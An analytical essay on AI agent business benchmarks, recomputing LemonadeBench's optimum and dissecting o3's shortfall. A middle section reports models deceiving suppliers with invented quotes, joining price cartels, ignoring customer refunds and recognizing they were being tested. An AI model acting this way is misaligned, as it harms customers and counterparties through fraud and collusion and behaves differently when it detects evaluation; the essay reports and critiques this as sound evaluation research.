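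Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) added three models to the results. The table compares average final balances with both the published estimate and the $50,000 version.

| Model | Final balance | Share of $63,000 | Share of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% | 22% |
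| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% | 11% |

Each column divides all the balances by a single number, so the ranking is the same in every column. The estimate affects only claims about how much room for improvement remains. A score of zero corresponds to an agent that never buys anything, spends its $500 on the machine's $2 daily fee, and runs out of money after 250 days.

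An agent can have a low balance for reasons other than bad ordering. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, which is an inventory mistake. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". An ordering model doesn't include fraudulent suppliers, so it can't explain that loss.

Some models may also know more about the simulator than the prompt includes. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, described how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled from the published paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. Fable still ranked only 12th. According to the report, it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

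### Profit from lies and cartels

Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench 2 record in July 2026, and Andon Labs published an account of its behavior. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location, it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games and broke 11 truces with its rivals. It recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved toward similar agreements.

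Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

An ordering model includes none of these acts, since it takes costs and demand as given and leaves out customer complaints. But their effect on profit can look the same as that of good management. Suppose two shops in the earlier market with certain demand compete until both charge $4 and together earn $120. If they agree to charge $6, they earn $160, the same increase that a single honest shop gets from finding the right price.

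It isn't clear how much of Opus 5's success came from misconduct. The cartels can't have raised its record balance of $11,182, because it had no rivals to collude with in that run. The refunds it avoided in the Arena come to about $108 a game, if it received as many valid requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, which won anyway. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo balance, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in its Arena games. It finished behind both of its rivals.

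Individual lies can still be profitable. In one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 a can for soda. It told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The second supplier matched that price, so the lie may have saved 35 cents a can.

Anyone scoring agents as a percentage of optimum would have to decide whether the reference policy may tell such lies. In the market where demand is certain, suppose honest bargaining can lower the unit cost to $1.50 and an invented quote can lower it to $1. The maximum profit is then $180.63 without the lie and $202.50 with it. A perfect honest agent would score 89 per cent against a reference policy that may lie, while a perfect liar would score 112 per cent against one that may not.

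Counting all the money is defensible. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells agents that they will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and the suppliers and customers aren't real. Several models have noticed this, including Fable 5, which considered skipping a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A researcher who wants to know how much a model would earn without restraint needs the full balance.

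But readers may take a percentage of optimal profit as a sign of how well the model would run a real business, and the simulator leaves out important costs that a real business could face. A real supplier might discover the lie and stop selling to the shop, and a court might fine the members of a cartel. In the example, an 11 per cent chance that the supplier noticed and sold nothing that day would cancel the gain from lying. Even if nobody noticed, the owner might not want the money. Profit from fraud shouldn't raise a score meant to measure business skill.

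The cleanest solution is to forbid such conduct in the prompt and leave it out of the solver's options. Honest agents and the reference policy would then face the same problem, and the benchmark could disqualify a run that broke the rules. Someone would have to identify the lies, which is difficult because models also misremember prices. Andon Labs uses a test that will miss some lies, since it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

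Subtracting dishonest profit afterwards would be harder still. If a lie gets the agent a cheaper batch of soda, the agent has more cash for its next order and may charge different prices for weeks, so the saving on that batch isn't the full gain. Measuring the full gain would require rerunning the rest of the year without the lie, and suppliers might reply differently the second time.

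## A claim of 70 per cent checked step by step

In LemonadeBench, the agent and the solver both choose the price, the opening hours and the stock. The rules fit on one page and include no suppliers the agent could lie to or rivals it could collude with. A reader can therefore use a calculator to check the headline score, the optimum and the reasons o3 fell short of it.

### The rules and the scores

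The player starts with $1,000 and runs the stand for 30 days. Each morning it can buy ingredients, which arrive immediately, then sets one price and the opening hours for the day. A cup of lemonade needs a lemon ($0.20), a unit of sugar ($0.10), a paper cup ($0.05) and water ($0.02), which comes to $0.37. Lemons keep for seven days, paper cups for 30 and sugar for 60. Ingredient prices move by up to 10 per cent from day to day, and each hour open costs $5.

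The number of customers in an hour is

(50 − 10p) × m × ε

where p is the price, m is a factor for the time of day, and ε is random noise, equally likely to be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The factor rises from 0.3 at 6 a.m. to 1.5 at noon and falls to 0.4 at 8 p.m. Over the 15 hours of a full day the factors add up to 13.1.

The prompt gives the recipe, the shelf lives and the hourly cost, but not the demand formula, the hourly factors or the range of ingredient prices. Each day starts a new conversation without the earlier ones, but the model gets a table showing the price, hours, customers and profit for every previous day, and whether the stand ran out.

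Vyas reports these results:

| | Profit | Share of $18,811 | Average price | Hours open per day | Days out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $13,301 | 70.7% | $2.24 | 9.5 | 3 |
| o4-mini | $11,195 | 59.5% | $1.78 | 10.0 | 7 |
| gpt-4.1 | $10,890 | 57.9% | $2.06 | 7.9 | 6 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | $5,435 | 28.9% | $1.00 | 12.0 | 30 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | $1,191 | 6.3% | $2.22 | 8.0 | 29 |

OpenAI released all five models in spring 2025, and Vyas's page for the benchmark lists no later ones. Current models would probably do much better, but these scores can't show it.

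Newer models have played similar games against other references. *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 days in an Indian general store, with copies of one model acting as manager, cashier, helper and bookkeeper. The best of four small open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, averaged a profit of 13,683 rupees, or 13 per cent of what a scripted shopkeeper earned. A shop that nobody managed lost 114,995 rupees, mostly in rent and wages. If that loss is taken as the zero point, Qwen's score becomes 59 per cent. The script also had the advantage of reading the stock directly and always writing to suppliers in their own language. Neither percentage is comparable with o3's 70.7 per cent.

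### Rebuilding the $18,811

A cup sold at price p earns p − 0.37, so an hour with a factor of 1 earns (50 − 10p)(p − 0.37) on average. The derivative is 53.7 − 20p, which is zero at a price of $2.685. Vyas rounds this to $2.69. At that price, an hour with a factor of 1 earns an average of $53.59 before the $5 hourly cost. Even the slowest hour, with a factor of 0.3, earns $16.08, which is more than $5, so the stand should open for all 15 hours. A day's profit is 53.59 × 13.1 − 75, or about $627, and 30 such days give $18,811.

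This calculation uses average demand and assumes that the stand never runs out or throws anything away. Those assumptions hardly affect the optimum here, though they would overstate it considerably in most of the problems described earlier. At $2.69, daily demand averages 303 cups with a standard deviation of about 5, and never exceeds 333. A seller who tops up to 333 sets of ingredients every morning never runs out, and the 30 or so left over sell the next day, long before the lemons spoil.

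Leftovers lose their value only on the last day, so an informed player of LemonadeBench faces a newsvendor problem once a month. The critical ratio that day is 0.86, the best order is about 308, and the uncertainty costs an expected $3.

The optimum leaves out the savings from buying on cheap days. A month's ingredients cost about $3,359 at normal prices, so buying everything at the full 10 per cent discount would save at most $336, about $182 of it on lemons. Deciding when to buy lemons is the only part of the game that calls for dynamic programming over stock of different ages, and it is worth at most 1 per cent of the optimum.

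Adding the whole $336 to the denominator would lower o3's score from 70.7 to 69.5 per cent. The $18,811 is therefore very close to the best profit that a seller who knew the demand formula could expect.

### Could a seller without the formula come close?

The models weren't given the demand formula, so part of the shortfall could come from having to learn it. A seller who earned nothing for three days and then played perfectly would finish with 90 per cent of the optimum. For learning alone to bring the result down to 70.7 per cent, the seller would have to earn nothing for almost nine days.

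A seller who guesses that demand falls in a straight line as price rises can learn much faster. Suppose the seller buys plenty of stock, opens all 15 hours, and charges $2 on the first day and $3 on the second. The first day earns about $566 and the second about $614, a total of $74 less than two perfect days would earn. Two points determine a line, so these two days can be enough to work out demand at every price. If the seller recovers the line exactly, the remaining 28 days are perfect and the final score is 99.6 per cent.

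Noise in the two days' sales would put the seller's estimate of the best price off by about 7 cents. This would cost only around $17 over the rest of the month, and the score would still be 99.5 per cent. Overbuying at the start also costs almost nothing, since a thousand sets of ingredients cost $370 and the seller would use them all by the fourth day.

The straight line is a lucky guess, because demand in the game is linear. But guessing the right shape matters less than one might expect. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, study a seller who assumes a straight line when the true demand curve may have another shape. The seller charges the price that currently looks best, then a slightly different price for the same length of time. The seller then fits a line to the sales, moves to the best price for that line, and repeats.

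Besbes and Zeevi prove that under fairly general conditions the price converges to the true optimum anyway. Demand at two nearby prices gives the local slope of the demand curve, so each step tends to raise true revenue. If the assumed model is too rigid, with only one adjustable number instead of two, the price may settle in the wrong place or swing back and forth.

These are long-run results, so they don't show what is possible in 30 days. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) shows that a seller who knows nothing about the parameters of a linear demand curve must lose revenue of order √T over T periods, relative to a seller who knows them. A run four times as long therefore has about twice the unavoidable loss, or half as much per day. The result gives the loss's growth rate but not its dollar amount for one month at a lemonade stand.

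### What a fair learner would have to be denied

The seller who tries $2 and then $3 relies on information that isn't in the prompt. It assumes that demand is linear and stays the same from day to day, that the early morning and late evening are worth opening for, and that one day's sales are a reliable guide. It also stocks enough to meet a level of demand it has never observed. A fair test would withhold the shape of the demand curve, the hourly pattern and the size of the noise, and give the seller only the daily table and the ordinary expectation that higher prices mean fewer customers.

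A cruder learner comes closer to this. It opens from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. and tries seven prices, from $1 to $4 in steps of 50 cents, for one day each. It keeps the price that earned the most, which is usually $2.50. On the eighth day it tries opening at 6 a.m., and on the ninth it tries closing at 9 p.m. Both changes raise profit, so it keeps them for the rest of the month. Its profit is about $17,035, or 91 per cent of the optimum. If it chooses $3 because of noise, it still earns about 90 per cent.

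| Seller | Profit | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the demand formula | $18,811 | 100% |
| Assumes a straight line, tries $2 and $3 | $18,720 | 99.5% |
| Tries seven prices, then longer hours | $17,035 | 91% |
| Earns nothing for three days, then plays perfectly | $16,930 | 90% |
| Tries seven prices plus two that nobody will pay | $15,690 | 83% |
| o3 | $13,301 | 70.7% |

I chose the range from $1 to $4 knowing the demand formula, which can make the learner look too good. A seller without the formula might also have tried $5 and $6, at which nobody buys, and those two wasted days would bring the score down to 83 per cent. The cruder learner also relies on stable demand. An agent that allowed for seasonal or weekday changes in demand would keep experimenting, but this is cheap near the top of the profit curve, where charging 30 cents too much or too little costs about $12 a day.

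These examples don't give the own-information optimum, but they make it unlikely that missing information explains most of a 29-point shortfall. Against the seller who lost three whole days, o3 would have scored 79 per cent.

Language models can learn a price by trial and error, though sometimes slowly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters set prices for a monopolist without knowing the demand function. It started between $1.33 and $1.50, tried prices as high as $5, and had settled by period 224 of 300 at $1.82, within 1 per cent of the best price. Under the published parameters, its opening prices earned roughly 56 to 80 per cent of the best profit per period. At that pace, the month at the lemonade stand would end long before the model found the right price.

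### Where o3's money went

Vyas breaks each model's losses down by cause. For o3, the listed losses total $2,168, but its profit was $5,510 below the optimum, so the breakdown leaves more than 60 per cent of the gap unexplained.

The missing money comes from how the breakdown treats stock. Vyas calculates the loss from a bad decision by changing only that decision and recalculating the day's profit with the stock the model actually had. This hides most of the loss from bad opening hours, because a stand that stays open longer needs more lemons.

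Suppose o3 has 300 sets of ingredients, charges $2.40 and opens for ten hours, from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. About 273 customers come. Opening for the full day would have brought 68 more, worth $112 after the extra $25 in opening costs. But with stock fixed at 300, only 27 of them could buy anything, so the calculated loss from the shorter hours is about $30.

The first column of figures in the table below comes from the breakdown. The second shows the figures if the stand can buy enough stock for longer hours, and its figure for opening hours is whatever the other causes don't explain.

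| Cause of o3's loss | Stock held fixed | Stock free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Buying on expensive days | $33 | $33 |
| Ingredients left at the end | $68 | $68 |
| Running out | $363 | $363 |
| Price | $647 | $647 |
| Opening hours | $1,057 | $4,399 |
| Total | $2,168 | $5,510 |

A remainder can include other errors, so it needs a separate check. o3 was open for 285 of a possible 450 hours. Even if it had always chosen the busiest hours, the hours it missed would have earned about $4,000 at the best price. It didn't always choose the busiest, so $4,399 is about right. The fixed stock therefore accounts for nearly all of the unexplained loss.

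The distortion is worst for the weakest model, gpt-4.1-nano. It opened for only eight hours a day, but this accounts for a loss of just $97 in the breakdown because it usually had nothing left to sell. With enough stock, it would have earned at least $6,000 in the hours it missed.

o3's prices were slightly too low, but its hours were much too short. A well-stocked stand that charged o3's average price of $2.24 and opened all day would have earned about $18,030, or 96 per cent of the optimum. Vyas instead writes that even the best model left nearly 30 per cent of the profit unrealized "through conservative pricing".

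On day 15, o3's reasoning included evidence that longer hours would raise profit. One more hour had brought in 23 more customers, who were worth about $47 at a price of $2.40, while the hour cost $5. The model still kept to ten hours. That routine earns about $504 a day, so even after two weeks of learning o3 was on course to earn only 80 per cent of the daily optimum.

The last day is the clearest case. o3 had 341 lemons that would be worthless by evening, and it forecast about 270 customers. It considered opening an hour earlier to get 10 to 15 more customers, which by its own estimate meant at least $24 of revenue at a cost of $5. The value of its leftover ingredients implies that it sold about 272 cups, which is what its usual hours would bring. If it had opened for the full day, it would have sold almost exactly 341.

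The design of the game may have made this harder. To carry out a planned series of experiments, a model with no memory of the previous day's reasoning has to work out the plan again from the table each morning. The profit column is also misleading. On day 15, o3 wrote that the recorded profit of $610 seemed to leave out ingredients, which it had paid for on an earlier day. A model that used this column to compare prices would confuse the effect of a price with the effect of buying ingredients.

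Poor use of feedback isn't confined to models from 2025. In the AutoVend simulation, Shi and colleagues found that assets grew more slowly per day in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45 in 13 of 15 runs. They point out that changing conditions may explain some of the slower growth. GLM-5.3-Flash tried four restocking moves that the warehouse couldn't supply, corrected them, and repeated all four five days later.

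### The wording that the evidence supports

Each model was run only once, but random demand matters little because the noise averages out within each day. Over the month, it changes a fixed strategy's profit by only about $60, or 0.3 per cent of the optimum. The larger unknown is how much o3's decisions would change in a second run.

Other simulations suggest the difference could be large. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times in the same simulated world. The standard deviation of final assets was about 11 per cent of the average for three of the models and 46 per cent for Kimi K3. In KiranaBench, Churiwal and colleagues saw Gemma 4 earn 37,226 rupees in one month and lose 40,762 in another, though each seed also changed the customers and the opening stock.

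If o3's profit varied by 11 per cent, its score would have a standard deviation of about 8 points. o4-mini's 1.6-point lead over gpt-4.1 would then be too small to distinguish from chance, though o3 would still be far ahead of gpt-4.1-nano. Vyas plans 30 runs per model for the next version, which would reduce that uncertainty from 8 points to about 1.4. o3's run cost $0.97, so 30 runs would have cost about $29.

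The score should also be compared with that of a simple rule. A stand that charged $2 every day, opened from 9 to 5 and never ran out would earn about $11,120, or 59 per cent of the optimum, level with o4-mini and gpt-4.1. On a scale where this rule scores zero and the optimum scores 100 per cent, o3 scores 28 per cent. An equally simple rule that charged $2 and opened all day would have earned 90 per cent of the optimum, more than any model.

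The phrase "capturing 70% of theoretical optimal" in the paper's abstract is arithmetically accurate. In one 30-day run in 2025, o3 earned 70.7 per cent of the expected profit of a seller who knew the demand formula, and lost most of the rest by closing the stand during profitable hours. This does not mean o3 has 70 per cent of the skill needed to manage perishable stock, because a seller who knows the formula hardly has to manage stock at all.
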